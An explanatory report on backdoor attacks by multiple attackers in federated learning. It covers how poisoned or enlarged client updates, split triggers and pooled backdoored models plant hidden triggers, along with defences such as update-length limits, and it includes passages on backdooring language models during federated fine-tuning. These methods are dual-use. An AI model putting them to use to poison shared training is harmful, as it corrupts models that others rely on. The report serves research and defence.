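# Backdoor poisoning by several attackers in federated learning, and where majority voting fails

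## What is federated learning, and what does it mean to backdoor it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type are good training data that few people want to upload to a data centre.

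Every participant in federated learning influences the shared model, and nobody can be sure that every participant is honest. A dishonest one can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. The damage depends on how many attackers there are, whether they have the same goal, and how the system combines participants' contributions.

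### One round of training

Researchers call the participants clients. Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model. Each selected client trains that model for a few passes over its own data and returns only the result, so the training data never leave the client. The server averages the results to produce the global model for the next round.

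The standard rule for the averaging step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In the version that Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, work with, it reads (with W for their L):

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) × Σ(W_i − G(t))

- G(t) is the global model at round t. For this purpose a model is just a long list of numbers, its parameters.
- W_i is the model that client i has after training on its own data.
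- W_i − G(t) is the client's update, meaning how far and in what direction its training moved each parameter.
- Σ adds up the updates of the m clients selected in that round.
- n is the number of clients in the whole system.
- η is the global learning rate, which sets how far the server moves the model in one round.

If η equals n/m, the global model becomes the average of the m returned models. With 100 clients and 10 selected per round, an η of 10 gives each update a weight of one tenth. An η of 1 reduces that weight to one hundredth, so the global model moves only a tenth of the way towards the average.

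Averaging dilutes an attacker's update. Suppose a parameter is 0.50, nine clients return 0.52, and the attacker, a tenth client, returns 0.72. If each client has a weight of one tenth, the new value is 0.54. It would have been 0.52 if the attacker had returned the same value as the others, so returning a value 0.20 higher raised the result by only 0.02.

The details of the rule vary between papers. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the amount of data it holds, so a client can gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset. Other papers use n for the number of clients in the sum, so comparing formulas requires checking what n counts.

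Averaging the parameters of separately trained models does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, and the result performed badly. When the two models started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, their average did better on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg therefore starts every selected client from the same global model in each round.

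Clients also hold different data. One phone may contain mostly photos of dogs and another mostly photos of trucks, and neither collection is representative of all clients' data. Such data is called non-IID because it violates the usual statistical assumption that data is "independent and identically distributed". Honest clients with non-IID data send back quite different updates, so an unusual update is weak evidence that a client is dishonest.

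### The backdoor and how to score it

Suppose the clients are training an image classifier with ten classes, including bird and truck. An attacker takes some of its own photos, puts a small patch of fixed pixels in the top left corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". It trains on these along with ordinary, correctly labelled photos. If the attack works, the model still recognises a normal truck but classifies a truck with the patch as a bird. The patch is the trigger, "bird" is the target class, and the rule connecting the two is the backdoor.

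Gu and colleagues introduced this recipe for ordinary, centralised training in *BadNets* (2017). They tested two triggers on images of handwritten digits, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of pixels. They ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a wrong target, and even for the least successful pair, the model gave the attacker's answer on all but 0.09% of the triggered images. Testing on clean images did not expose the attack. In a variant that changed the label of every digit, the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was even 0.03 percentage points lower than the original network's.

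A trigger can also be something already in the scene, such as a racing stripe on a car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mostly study backdoors with this kind of trigger, which they call semantic backdoors. The rest of this report uses the simpler case, a patch, as its running example.

Two numbers describe the result of an attack. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2023), most attack strategies succeed only if both are high, since a visibly broken model will not stay in use.

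An attack success rate needs to be compared with the rate a model with no backdoor would give, which is roughly 10% on a ten-class task. If the test set has equally many images of each class, and such a model ignores the patch and spreads its mistakes evenly across the classes, it will label one image in ten "bird", whatever its accuracy. Someone who puts the patch on every test image and counts the "bird" answers will then report an attack success rate of 10%, even though the model has no backdoor.

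The baseline drops if the tester first removes the real birds. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review of backdoor attacks that use several clients, defines attack success this way, on non-target inputs only. If a clean model is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it labels about 1.1% of the other images as birds. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports similarly low scores for an attacker that takes part in a single round without enlarging its update. Attack success averaged 1.68% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photos), 2.69% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 0.35% on MNIST (handwritten digits), all ten-class datasets.

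So a reported 10% may mean either no backdoor or a weak one, depending on the way of counting. The safest check is to run the same triggered images through a model that nobody attacked.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker inside a federated system can interfere at two points. In data poisoning, it alters only its own training data, adding the patch and changing the labels, and then trains and reports like any other client. In model poisoning, it alters the update it sends to the server, usually multiplying it by a large factor so that the server's averaging doesn't reduce it to almost nothing.

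Most attacks in the literature combine data poisoning and model poisoning, because an attacker needs triggered images to create the malicious update before enlarging it. The distinction still matters when reading results, because data poisoning requires control only of the training data, while model poisoning requires control of the client's software. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker controls everything on the client's side, including the data, the training procedure, its settings and the final parameters. An attack success rate achieved with that much control is weak evidence of what a client could do by mislabelling photos alone.

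### What the server can see

In ordinary machine learning, the people who train the model can look through the data and throw out suspicious examples. In federated learning they can't, because the reason for using it is to keep the data on the clients. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that this gives an attacker complete control over its own examples, labels and updates, but that the attacker holds only a small slice of the training data and does not know what the rest looks like.

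The server could examine the updates instead, but updates leak private information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model that has a separate parameter for each word. Training changes a word's parameter only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words the user typed.

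Their remedy is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 10. A sends 3 + 7 + 2 = 12, B sends 5 − 7 + 10 = 8, and C sends 4 − 2 − 10 = −8. The total is 12, the same as 3 + 5 + 4, but the server can't work out any client's value from its message. The full protocol works with remainders, so that a masked value looks completely random, and has extra steps that let it tolerate up to a third of the phones dropping out halfway.

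FedAvg needs only the sum of the clients' updates, so it runs unchanged under secure aggregation. The protocol protects clients from a curious server, but it doesn't protect against poisoned updates. In every threat model that Bonawitz and colleagues consider, the users follow the rules. A poisoned update is masked and summed like the honest ones, so the server can neither spot it nor trace it to its sender.

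Secure aggregation is optional. Any defence that compares or filters individual updates works only if the server can see them, so using one means giving up some privacy or protecting it another way.

### One plan or several

"Several attackers" can describe quite different situations. In the simplest, the attackers collude, and every malicious client uses the same patch and the same target class, so they act as one attacker who submits more updates.

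Colluders can also divide the work. In the distributed backdoor attack (Xie et al., 2020), each malicious client trains on one piece of the patch, and the attacker later activates the backdoor with the whole patch. Even attackers with different targets may be colluding. *Act in Collusion* (2024) describes an adversary that controls several devices and gives them different trigger-target pairs to plant several backdoors in the same model.

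Independent attackers do not coordinate. Each has its own trigger and target class, and may not know that the others exist. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) imagine competing companies that jointly train a recommendation model, any of which might try to make it favour its own products. In practice, such backdoors can interfere with each other, although a model could in principle learn to output "bird" for one patch and "truck" for another. *Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this interference to the attackers building similar internal mappings for different targets.

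The same number of attackers can also mean a much heavier attack in one paper than in another, because a client influences a round only if the server selects it. With 5 malicious clients among 100 and 10 selected at random each round, about 58% of rounds contain no attacker. Some experiments avoid this by putting every attacker into every round. The original image experiments on the distributed attack did so when the attack ran over many rounds. Lian and colleagues found that most of the nineteen studies they reviewed report how many malicious clients exist but not how many take part per round.

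### Averaging and voting

In the methods described so far, the server repeatedly combines all the clients' updates into one model during training. All predictions come from that model, so a successful backdoor is present whenever the system makes a prediction.

Alternatively, the server can combine answers. It divides the clients into separate groups and trains one model per group. Each model predicts a class for a given input, and the class with the most votes becomes the final prediction. A counterpart in centralised training is Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into disjoint parts and trains a model on each. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists it as a defence.

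Voting still relies on averaging, because each group's model is made by averaging within the group. If 100 clients are split into ten groups of ten and every client takes part in every round, a malicious client makes up a tenth of its group instead of a hundredth of the whole, so it has a better chance of corrupting its group's model. But it cannot affect the other nine models, which is the basis of the guarantee that voting offers. The vote also uses only the finished models' answers, so it does not require the server to see any client's individual update.

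Researchers call this a majority vote, but they usually mean a plurality. If four of ten group models label a photo "bird", three label it "cat" and three label it "truck", the answer is "bird", even though six models chose something else. The vote margin is the gap between the winner and the runner-up, which here is one vote.

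## How do poisoned clients shift one averaged model, and how much do allies add?

A client that tampers only with its own photos can shift the global model only slightly towards the backdoor each time the server selects it, and honest clients partly undo that shift in the rounds between. Allies make these shifts more frequent, but how much this helps the attack depends on whether their updates point in the same direction.

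### From mislabelled photos to a shifted average

Suppose the attacker trains on a photo of a truck with the patch in the corner and the label "bird". The global model it has just received classifies the photo as "truck", so training adjusts each parameter slightly to make "bird" more likely for that photo. The attacker's data also include trucks without the patch, labelled "truck", and an adjustment that made the model label every truck "bird" would raise the error on those. Predicting "bird" for trucks only when the patch is present fits both kinds of photo, so after a few passes over the data the attacker's copy has a working backdoor.

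The poisoned client's update therefore combines what it learned from clean photos with a change that links the patch to "bird". With ten equally weighted clients, averaging shrinks that change to a tenth of its size in the global model. Honest clients have no photos with the patch, so their data doesn't directly counteract what remains.

A tenth of a poisoned client's change is usually too little to alter the prediction. A classifier scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. If the patch has to raise the bird score by 5 points to overtake "truck", and the diluted change raises it by about 0.5, the prediction is still "truck". A client that only poisons its data therefore has to take part again before its earlier contribution fades.

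### How often the server selects an attacker

If the server selects 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, a lone attacker takes part in 10% of rounds. On average, nine honest rounds pass between its appearances, and it has a 12% chance of not being selected at all in a given stretch of 20 rounds.

Four attackers bring the average to 0.4 per round. The chance of at least one is a little below 40%, because two or more sometimes land in the same round. To find it, work out the chance that all four are among the 90 clients left out. The first attacker has 90 such places out of 100, the next has 89 out of 99, and so on:

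(90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 0.652

Of all rounds, 65.2% contain no attacker, 30.0% contain exactly one, and 4.9% contain two or more. All four attackers appear together about once in 18,700 rounds.

### Building up and wearing off

A toy model shows how these appearances add up. Let b be the strength of the backdoor in the global model, where 0 means no backdoor and 1 means a backdoor as strong as in the attacker's own copy. Assume that an attacker always returns a model with strength 1, and that an honest client's training wears away 5% of whatever backdoor it receives. If k of the ten selected clients are attackers, then:

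new b = k/10 + (1 − k/10) × 0.95 × b

One attacker's first appearance raises b from 0 to 0.10. Nine honest rounds reduce it to 0.063, and a second appearance raises it to 0.154. When clients are selected at random, the average strength settles at p / (p + r − pr), where p is the attackers' share of all clients and r is the rate of wear, here 0.05.

| Attackers among 100 clients | Average per round | Rounds with at least one | Average backdoor strength in the toy model |
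|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 34.8% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 67.0% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 90.5% | 0.83 |

Here the first allies add the most. Going from one attacker to four multiplies the backdoor's strength by 2.7, while going from four to twenty less than doubles it. How fast honest training removes the backdoor matters as much as the number of attackers. If it removed only 1% per round, a lone attacker would reach a strength of 0.50. The 5% removal rate is invented, and a real network has millions of parameters that don't all fade at the same rate, so the table illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to predict how a particular system would behave.

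How quickly a backdoor fades varies a lot. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round training run. Backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, because at that stage all clients are still learning the same common patterns and their combined update is large. Those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last, because by then honest updates mostly reflect quirks of each client's own data and largely cancel out in the average.

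How well a backdoor works also depends on its trigger. In the same experiments, a backdoor triggered by cars in front of a striped wall worked better than one triggered by green cars. The researchers suspect that green cars look more like honest clients' photos, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner. Backdoors lasted in their word-prediction model for a more direct reason. Parameters tied to individual words made up 94% of the model, and a client changes a word's parameters only if the word occurs in its own text. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase therefore sits mostly in parameters that few other clients change.

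### Ordinary updates against enlarged ones

An attacker that controls the client's software can multiply its update by n/η, which exactly offsets the weight η/n that the server gives it. If the honest updates roughly cancel each other out, the global model becomes almost a copy of the attacker's in a single round. This attack is called model replacement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared it with an attack in which clients trained on poisoned data but sent updates of ordinary size.

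Their image task used CIFAR-10 with moderately non-IID data and 100 clients, 10 of them selected per round. The triggers were features of real photos, such as a racing stripe, and the target class was "bird". They held three photos with each feature out of the attacker's training and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. The text task used 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with 100 selected per round, and the attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word. The enlargement factor was 100 in both tasks.

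A single enlarged update from one client immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, which then gradually declined. A single poisoned update of ordinary size failed to plant the backdoor. One enlarged update could also plant ten different sentence backdoors, each with at least 90% accuracy immediately afterwards.

Data poisoning came closer to matching enlarged updates when attackers could return in later rounds, but it needed far more clients. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients and enlarged updates matched a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. Over the experiment's 100 rounds, those shares amount to about 10 and 200 appearances. On the Reddit task, enlarged updates reached 50% average backdoor accuracy with 0.01% of clients, while data poisoning needed 2.5% for a similar effect. Eight clients out of 83,293 can expect about one appearance in 100 rounds, compared with about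 250 for 2.5% of the clients. The paper's introduction gives 400 as the number of clients data poisoning needs, which doesn't match the roughly 2,080 that make up 2.5%.

Data poisoning did even worse when the trigger was a patch of pixels, as in the running example. Backdoor accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as with no backdoor. Enlarged updates did plant the patch backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, η was 1, so honest clients moved the model only a tenth of the way towards their average in each round. The attacker could compensate by enlarging its update, but honest clients did not enlarge theirs, so they probably weakened the backdoor more slowly than they would have under full averaging.

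### What happens when attackers are rare

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested attackers under less favourable conditions. Each of the 3,383 clients held about 100 images of digits handwritten by one person, and 30 clients were selected per round. The attackers wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 of these people as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled versions of those 7s, so their training worked directly against the backdoor. In Bagdasaryan's image experiments, by contrast, only the attacker had training photos with the trigger feature.

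The main comparison was between 3.3% and 0.33% malicious clients, or about 112 and 11 people. Each share was tested under two schedules. With random selection, the number of attackers varied from round to round. With a fixed frequency, exactly one attacker appeared in every round for the larger share and in every tenth round for the smaller. All attackers enlarged their updates, so the experiment measures model poisoning.

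Success depended heavily on the share of attackers, and Sun and colleagues concluded that it degrades once the share falls below 1%. That threshold is approximate, because it lies somewhere between the two shares they compared. The fixed schedule was slightly more effective than random selection, probably because attackers selected in the same round split a single enlarged update, so the extra attackers added nothing. With 3.3% attackers and 30 clients chosen per round, random selection averages one attacker per round but leaves about 36% of rounds with none.

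The next defense limited the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. The attackers knew the limit and trained to stay within it. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and hardly affected the main task. A limit of 5 did not stop it, though adding a little random noise to the updates helped.

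This experiment also bears on data poisoning, because a limit of 3 keeps a malicious client's update to about one and a half times the length of a large honest one. That isn't far from what a client would send if it only trained on mislabelled photos. Even with such a client in every round, the backdoor mostly failed. But honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the target images, which made the attack harder. A backdoor triggered by a patch that no honest client has seen might survive better.

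### Splitting one trigger among allies

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), an attacker who controls several clients gives each of them only a piece of a patch instead of the same whole patch. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, used four pieces in their image experiments and found that the whole patch worked better than any single piece, even though no client had trained on the whole patch.

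Each client trains the model to treat its own piece of the trigger as some evidence for "bird". When a photo of a truck carries all four pieces, their combined evidence can outweigh the evidence for "truck", even where one piece alone wouldn't.

The most quoted result comes from attacks with enlarged updates on MNIST. Fifty rounds after the attack ended, the split trigger still succeeded on 89% of test images and the undivided trigger on 21%. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels about equal, but the four clients with the split trigger sent enlarged updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the attacker with the undivided trigger sent one only in round 18. Some of the difference may come from the three additional attacks.

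The other experiments left the updates at ordinary size and let the attack build up over many rounds. The split trigger always did better there too, but all the attackers took part in every round. On the image tasks, they made up four of the ten participants, whereas random selection from 100 clients would include an average of 0.4 attackers per round. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how four data-poisoning allies would do in an ordinary system.

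Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, criticised that set-up for the same reason and had each malicious client attack once, with an enlarged update. Their method, FCBA, gives each malicious client a different combination of pieces, which can be a single piece. Four pieces make 2⁴ − 2 = 14 combinations, excluding the empty one and the complete patch, so 14 of the 100 clients were malicious.

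After a further 120 rounds, FCBA's attack success rate was 99.52% on MNIST, against 64.64% for DBA. The figures were 79.52% and 70.72% on CIFAR-10, and 57.78% and 0.95% on German traffic signs. The two attacks again altered a similar number of pixels. But FCBA needs 14 clients where DBA needs four, and if the DBA runs used four, FCBA also had more than three times as many enlarged updates. The results show that 14 coordinated clients can plant a long-lasting backdoor, but it is harder to tell how much of that comes from the choice of combinations.

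The number of combinations also grows fast, and nine pieces would require 510 clients. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by spreading the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker controls. Its attackers also choose the best position for the patch in each photo, pick the photos that contribute most to the backdoor, and train longer if their copy of the model lags behind their allies' copies.

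Feng and colleagues list the smallest share of malicious clients each method needs. For 100 clients and four pieces, it is 4% for DBA, 14% for FCBA and 1% for SADBA. Each percentage is the number of clients the design needs to hand out its pieces, divided by the total number of clients. It is not a measured threshold, so an attack can meet it and still fail.

A bigger problem is that SADBA's high success rates in the early rounds of some CIFAR-10 runs may reflect a broken model rather than a hidden backdoor. In the runs with 400 clients, main-task accuracy started at 10% to 13% after the attack and reached only 20% to 24% after 50 rounds. A model that answered "bird" to everything would score 10% on the main task and 100% on attack success. Feng and colleagues note that accuracy dips and then recovers, but a model this inaccurate would be hard to overlook.

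### Pulling towards one finished model

Allies who only poison their own data can weaken each other's effect on the averaged model. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, measured the angles between clients' updates on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. The more unevenly the classes were spread over clients, the further apart the honest updates pointed. Updates from data-poisoning clients scattered about as widely, because each of those clients also trained on its own unusual mix of data. Their updates therefore partly cancelled out in the average, even though they were all trying to plant the same backdoor.

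The CollaPois attack avoids this by training only once. The attacker pools the data of all its clients, adds triggers and trains a complete backdoored model, which it gives to every malicious client. Whenever the server selects one of these clients, the client skips training and sends the difference between the backdoored model and the current global model, multiplied by a random number between 0.9 and 1. All the malicious updates therefore pull the global model towards the backdoored model. This is model poisoning, even though the updates aren't enlarged a hundredfold.

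Lai and colleagues also derive how many allies the attack needs in a worst case. They ask when the malicious pull outweighs the honest clients' combined resistance in a single round, assuming that honest updates lean the opposite way and that all updates have about the same length. Let β be the angle between an honest update and the direction exactly opposed to the attack. Each honest client then resists with strength cos β, which they approximate as 1 − β²/2, with β in radians. If the angles have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the random multipliers lie between a and b, the required share of malicious clients is:

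share ≥ (2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

With multipliers between 0.9 and 1 and no spread in the angles, an angle of 60° requires 32% malicious clients, 75° requires 13%, and 80° requires 2.6%. The requirement reaches zero at about 81°, a slightly smaller angle than it should, because the approximation understates the true cosine. More diverse data produces larger angles, so fewer attackers suffice. In the proof, success means only that the global model moves closer to the backdoored one in that round, which does not guarantee that triggered photos will receive the target class.

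The experiments used two datasets, FEMNIST with 3,400 clients and a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment with 5,600. The server selected each client with a probability of 1% per round. Lai and colleagues compared FedAvg with two methods that also adapt the model to each client, and varied how unevenly the classes were distributed. Malicious clients made up 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the total. The smallest share amounted to 5 clients on the tweets and 4 on FEMNIST, where an attacker would appear about once in 25 rounds. (The paper counts 0.5% of the FEMNIST clients as 7, but it should be 17.)

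With 1% malicious clients, CollaPois averaged a 91.25% attack success rate on FEMNIST. On a dataset of tweets, it beat data poisoning, the best of the older attacks, by 25.56%. The tweet results are harder to interpret because the success rate counts all test inputs, including tweets that a clean model would already assign to the target class. That would be roughly half of them, since the original dataset has only positive and negative labels.

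Uneven data helped CollaPois less than the theory might suggest. Its success rate was 83.33% with the most uneven distribution and 79.89% with the most even one. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite with FCBA, which did markedly worse when the data became very uneven. They attribute this to the general difficulty of training a good model on such data. The attacks' designs could also explain the difference, because FCBA's clients each train on their own data, while CollaPois clients all send updates towards one model that the attacker has already trained.

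The average also hides large differences between honest clients. In the methods that adapt the model to each client, everyone ends up with a slightly different model and hence a different exposure to the backdoor. Lai and colleagues ranked honest clients by the sum of their accuracy on clean inputs and their attack success rate, and compared each group's mix of classes with that of the attackers' pooled data. These are the FEMNIST results, where 1 would mean an identical mix:

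| Honest clients, ranked from most affected | Similarity to the attackers' data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.49% |
| Next 24% | 0.91 | 67.11% |
| Next 25% | 0.90 | 58.21% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.85 | 31.60% |

Honest clients whose data resembled the attackers' data suffered most. The average attack success rate, weighted by group size, is about 47%, but the rates for the most and least affected clients are far from it. Lai and colleagues argue that a client with similar data produces updates that point in a similar direction to the malicious ones, so its training does little to remove the backdoor. The ranking of the groups fits that explanation, but the middle groups differ by only 0.01 in similarity and by almost 9 percentage points in attack success, so something else must also matter.

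Even the smallest group of attackers, 0.1% of clients, had an average success rate of 74.65% against the most affected quarter of honest clients, despite defensive training rules. With 0.5% malicious clients, the rate was 86.12%. These rates are high partly because attack success helped decide which clients belonged to that quarter. On FEMNIST with 0.1% malicious clients, however, limiting update sizes or adding noise under FedAvg cut the success rate to 4.55%, while also lowering clean accuracy by 23.83%.

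### A smooth rise or a threshold?

Adding attackers generally raises the backdoor's success rate, but the rise may not be steady. The toy model helps explain why. Its backdoor strength rises smoothly, from 0.38 with three attackers to 0.45 with four, but a classifier's answer changes only when one class's score overtakes another's. If the patch needs a strength of 0.40 to make the model label a particular photo of a truck as a bird, three attackers fail on that photo and four succeed. The success rate will jump if most photos need about the same strength and climb gradually if the strength needed varies widely.

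A jump of this kind appears in *FedGraph* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models that clients fine-tune together. Under plain averaging, an attack in the style of BadNets succeeded 13.27% of the time with one malicious client, 15.31% with two and 72.63% with three. There were probably ten clients in total, because a detector tested in the same runs had false-alarm rates of one in nine with one attacker and one in eight with two. The jump would then fall between 20% and 30% malicious clients.

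*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) found a similarly steep increase in attack success during instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of requests and good answers. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when 10% of clients held poisoned data, and more than 60% of the time when 40% did. In both cases, a tenth of each affected client's examples were poisoned. If clients hold equal amounts of data, the poisoned share of all examples therefore rose from 1% to 4%, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more poisoned clients from that of more poisoned examples.

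Neither result gives a threshold that carries over to other systems. CollaPois affected many clients at 0.1%, while data poisoning in the instruction-tuning study had almost no effect at 10%, but the two differ in task, model and what the attacker controls. Lai and colleagues also ran ordinary data poisoning and model replacement on the tweets, and the results changed only modestly between 0.1% and 1% malicious clients. A tenfold increase in attackers can therefore make little difference in one range, even though a single extra attacker makes a large difference in another.

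Shares of 20% or more are also high for a system with thousands of clients. Lai and colleagues cite 0.01% to 10% as the range that other researchers consider practical. Recent tests still go well beyond that range. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, makes four of its 20 clients malicious, and all 20 take part in every round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to practice, with a malicious share of 1% to 10% and attackers selected by the same random draw as other clients. But it doesn't specify how much some attacks enlarge their updates or how much of its data each malicious client poisons, so a success rate at 1% can't be compared with the ones Bagdasaryan or Sun measured.

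## What happens when the attackers want different things?

Independent attackers often weaken one another's backdoors, but the size of the effect varies widely between experiments. In some, one attacker succeeds and the others fail almost completely, while in others, eight backdoors with eight different target classes work in the same model. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much influence each attacker keeps when a new one joins, and on how easily the network can distinguish their triggers. Unlike a single adversary who controls all the malicious clients, attackers who don't know about each other can't plan for these factors.

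### Rival triggers in a shared pool of data

The worst result for attackers comes from an experiment without federated learning. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021), contributors gave their images to one party, which trained a single model on all of them. That party supplied 40% of the images, and the attackers supplied the other 60% in equal shares. Each attacker put its trigger on a fifth of its images and changed the labels of those images. The triggers were scattered pixels with random positions and colours, so every attacker had a different pattern.

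A lone attacker succeeded on 95.3% of triggered MNIST images. Two attackers managed 55.0% and 51.1%, and with four, nobody got above 14%:

| Attackers | Share of the pool that each one poisoned | Attack success rates, MNIST | Attack success rates, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 95.3% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 6% | 51.1% to 55.0% | 45.3% to 49.4% |
| 3 | 4% | 24.4% to 31.6% | 21.6% to 38.3% |
| 4 | 3% | 5.0% to 13.3% | 11.6% to 14.1% |
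| 5 | 2.4% | 5.0% to 13.3% | 3.3% to 18.3% |

A clean ten-class model can show a backdoor success rate of up to about 10% by chance, so the backdoors had largely stopped working with four or five attackers. Datta and colleagues call this backfiring.

The second column shows a problem with the design. The attackers together always held 60% of the pool, so adding attackers reduced each one's share. In another set of MNIST runs, mean success was 96.3% with one attacker, 45.0% with two, 15.5% with five and 8.6% with ten. Dividing 96.3% by the number of attackers gives 48.2%, 19.3% and 9.6%. These figures are close enough to the results that the smaller shares might account for most of the decline. Testing this would require a run in which a lone attacker has a fifth of the usual share and clean images fill the rest of the pool, but the paper doesn't report one.

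An attacker's share of the pool doesn't fully explain its success, though. When one of the five attackers doubled its poisoning rate from 0.2 to 0.4, its success rate on MNIST rose from 13.3% to 98.3%. It was then poisoning 4.8% of the pool, less than the 6% that each of two attackers had poisoned when they succeeded about half the time. But the poisoning rate in this experiment sets the trigger's size and density as well as the number of poisoned images, so doubling it also increased the number of altered pixels in the trigger at least fourfold. The more conspicuous trigger seems to have mattered more than the number of images carrying it. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the attacker's success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, and all four of its rivals ended up below 10%.

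When all five attackers raised the rate to 0.9, they all failed, with success rates of about 3% on MNIST and 7% to 8% on CIFAR-10. This is hard to explain, because the attackers in these runs shared a target class, "2" on MNIST and "bird" on CIFAR-10. (In a separate comparison, giving each attacker its own class usually lowered success further.) More than half of the MNIST pool was now images covered in coloured speckles and labelled "2". If the model had learned to classify every speckled image as a "2", all five attacks would have succeeded. Datta and colleagues argue that when many patterns point to one class, no single pattern has much effect on the model. That could explain why one of the triggers failed, but not why all of them did.

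Rivalry among attackers also did not protect the model's accuracy on clean images. With 100 attackers on MNIST, that accuracy dropped from 96.1% to 68.1%, even though the attackers' mean success rate was only 5.1%.

Datta and colleagues used this interference as a defence. The party that trains the model adds random patterns to some of its own images and keeps the correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore such patterns. Against a lone attacker on MNIST, this cut the attack's success rate from 96.3% to 2.0%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 82.6%.

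Their other defence trains a separate model for each contributor, leaving out that contributor's data, and uses that model on any image the contributor submits. It cut the attack success rate to 2.4% and kept accuracy at 90.1%. However, it requires knowing who submitted each image, and two attackers who swap triggers can defeat it, because the model trained without one attacker's data is still trained on the other's.

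### Eight rivals in one federated model

Nguyen and colleagues tested up to eight rival attackers in a federated system with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. Each attacker had its own target class and its own trigger, a solid 24-pixel rectangle in the top left corner of the image, with shapes ranging from 1×24 to 24×1. The attacks began once the model had finished learning its main task, and in the main runs the attackers did not enlarge their updates. Besides mislabelling photos, they trained differently from honest clients, making six passes over their data instead of two, at half the learning rate.

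When the number of attackers rose from one to eight, the mean attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST and from 96.8% to 84.8% on MNIST, but rose from 61.3% to 76.8% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photos in 200 classes, it fell from 93.6% to 0.02%. At face value, rivalry between attackers lowered their success on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

Those averages mix triggers of unequal strength, because each additional attacker brought a new one. Following a single trigger gives a fairer comparison. These are the success rates of the first attacker's trigger as rivals joined:

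| Attackers | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 61.3% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 86.3% | 96.4% | 45.4% | 89.3% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 99.5% | 32.0% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 99.3% | 41.0% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 87.9% | 99.3% | 48.4% | 54.2% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 48.7% | 24.6% |
| 7 | 86.6% | 99.1% | 46.6% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 86.5% | 99.4% | 55.9% | 0.01% |

The apparent benefit of adding attackers on CIFAR-10 is misleading. Two rivals cut the first trigger's success almost in half, and it never quite recovered. The average rose only because most of the later triggers worked better than the first. Elsewhere, Nguyen and colleagues report that lone attackers on CIFAR-10 scored between 74% and 91%, with a mean of 85.9% over all eight triggers. The 61.3% in the table is below that range, so the two sets of runs must differ, perhaps in length. Eight attackers together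 averaged 76.8%, which is lower than the lone attackers' mean.

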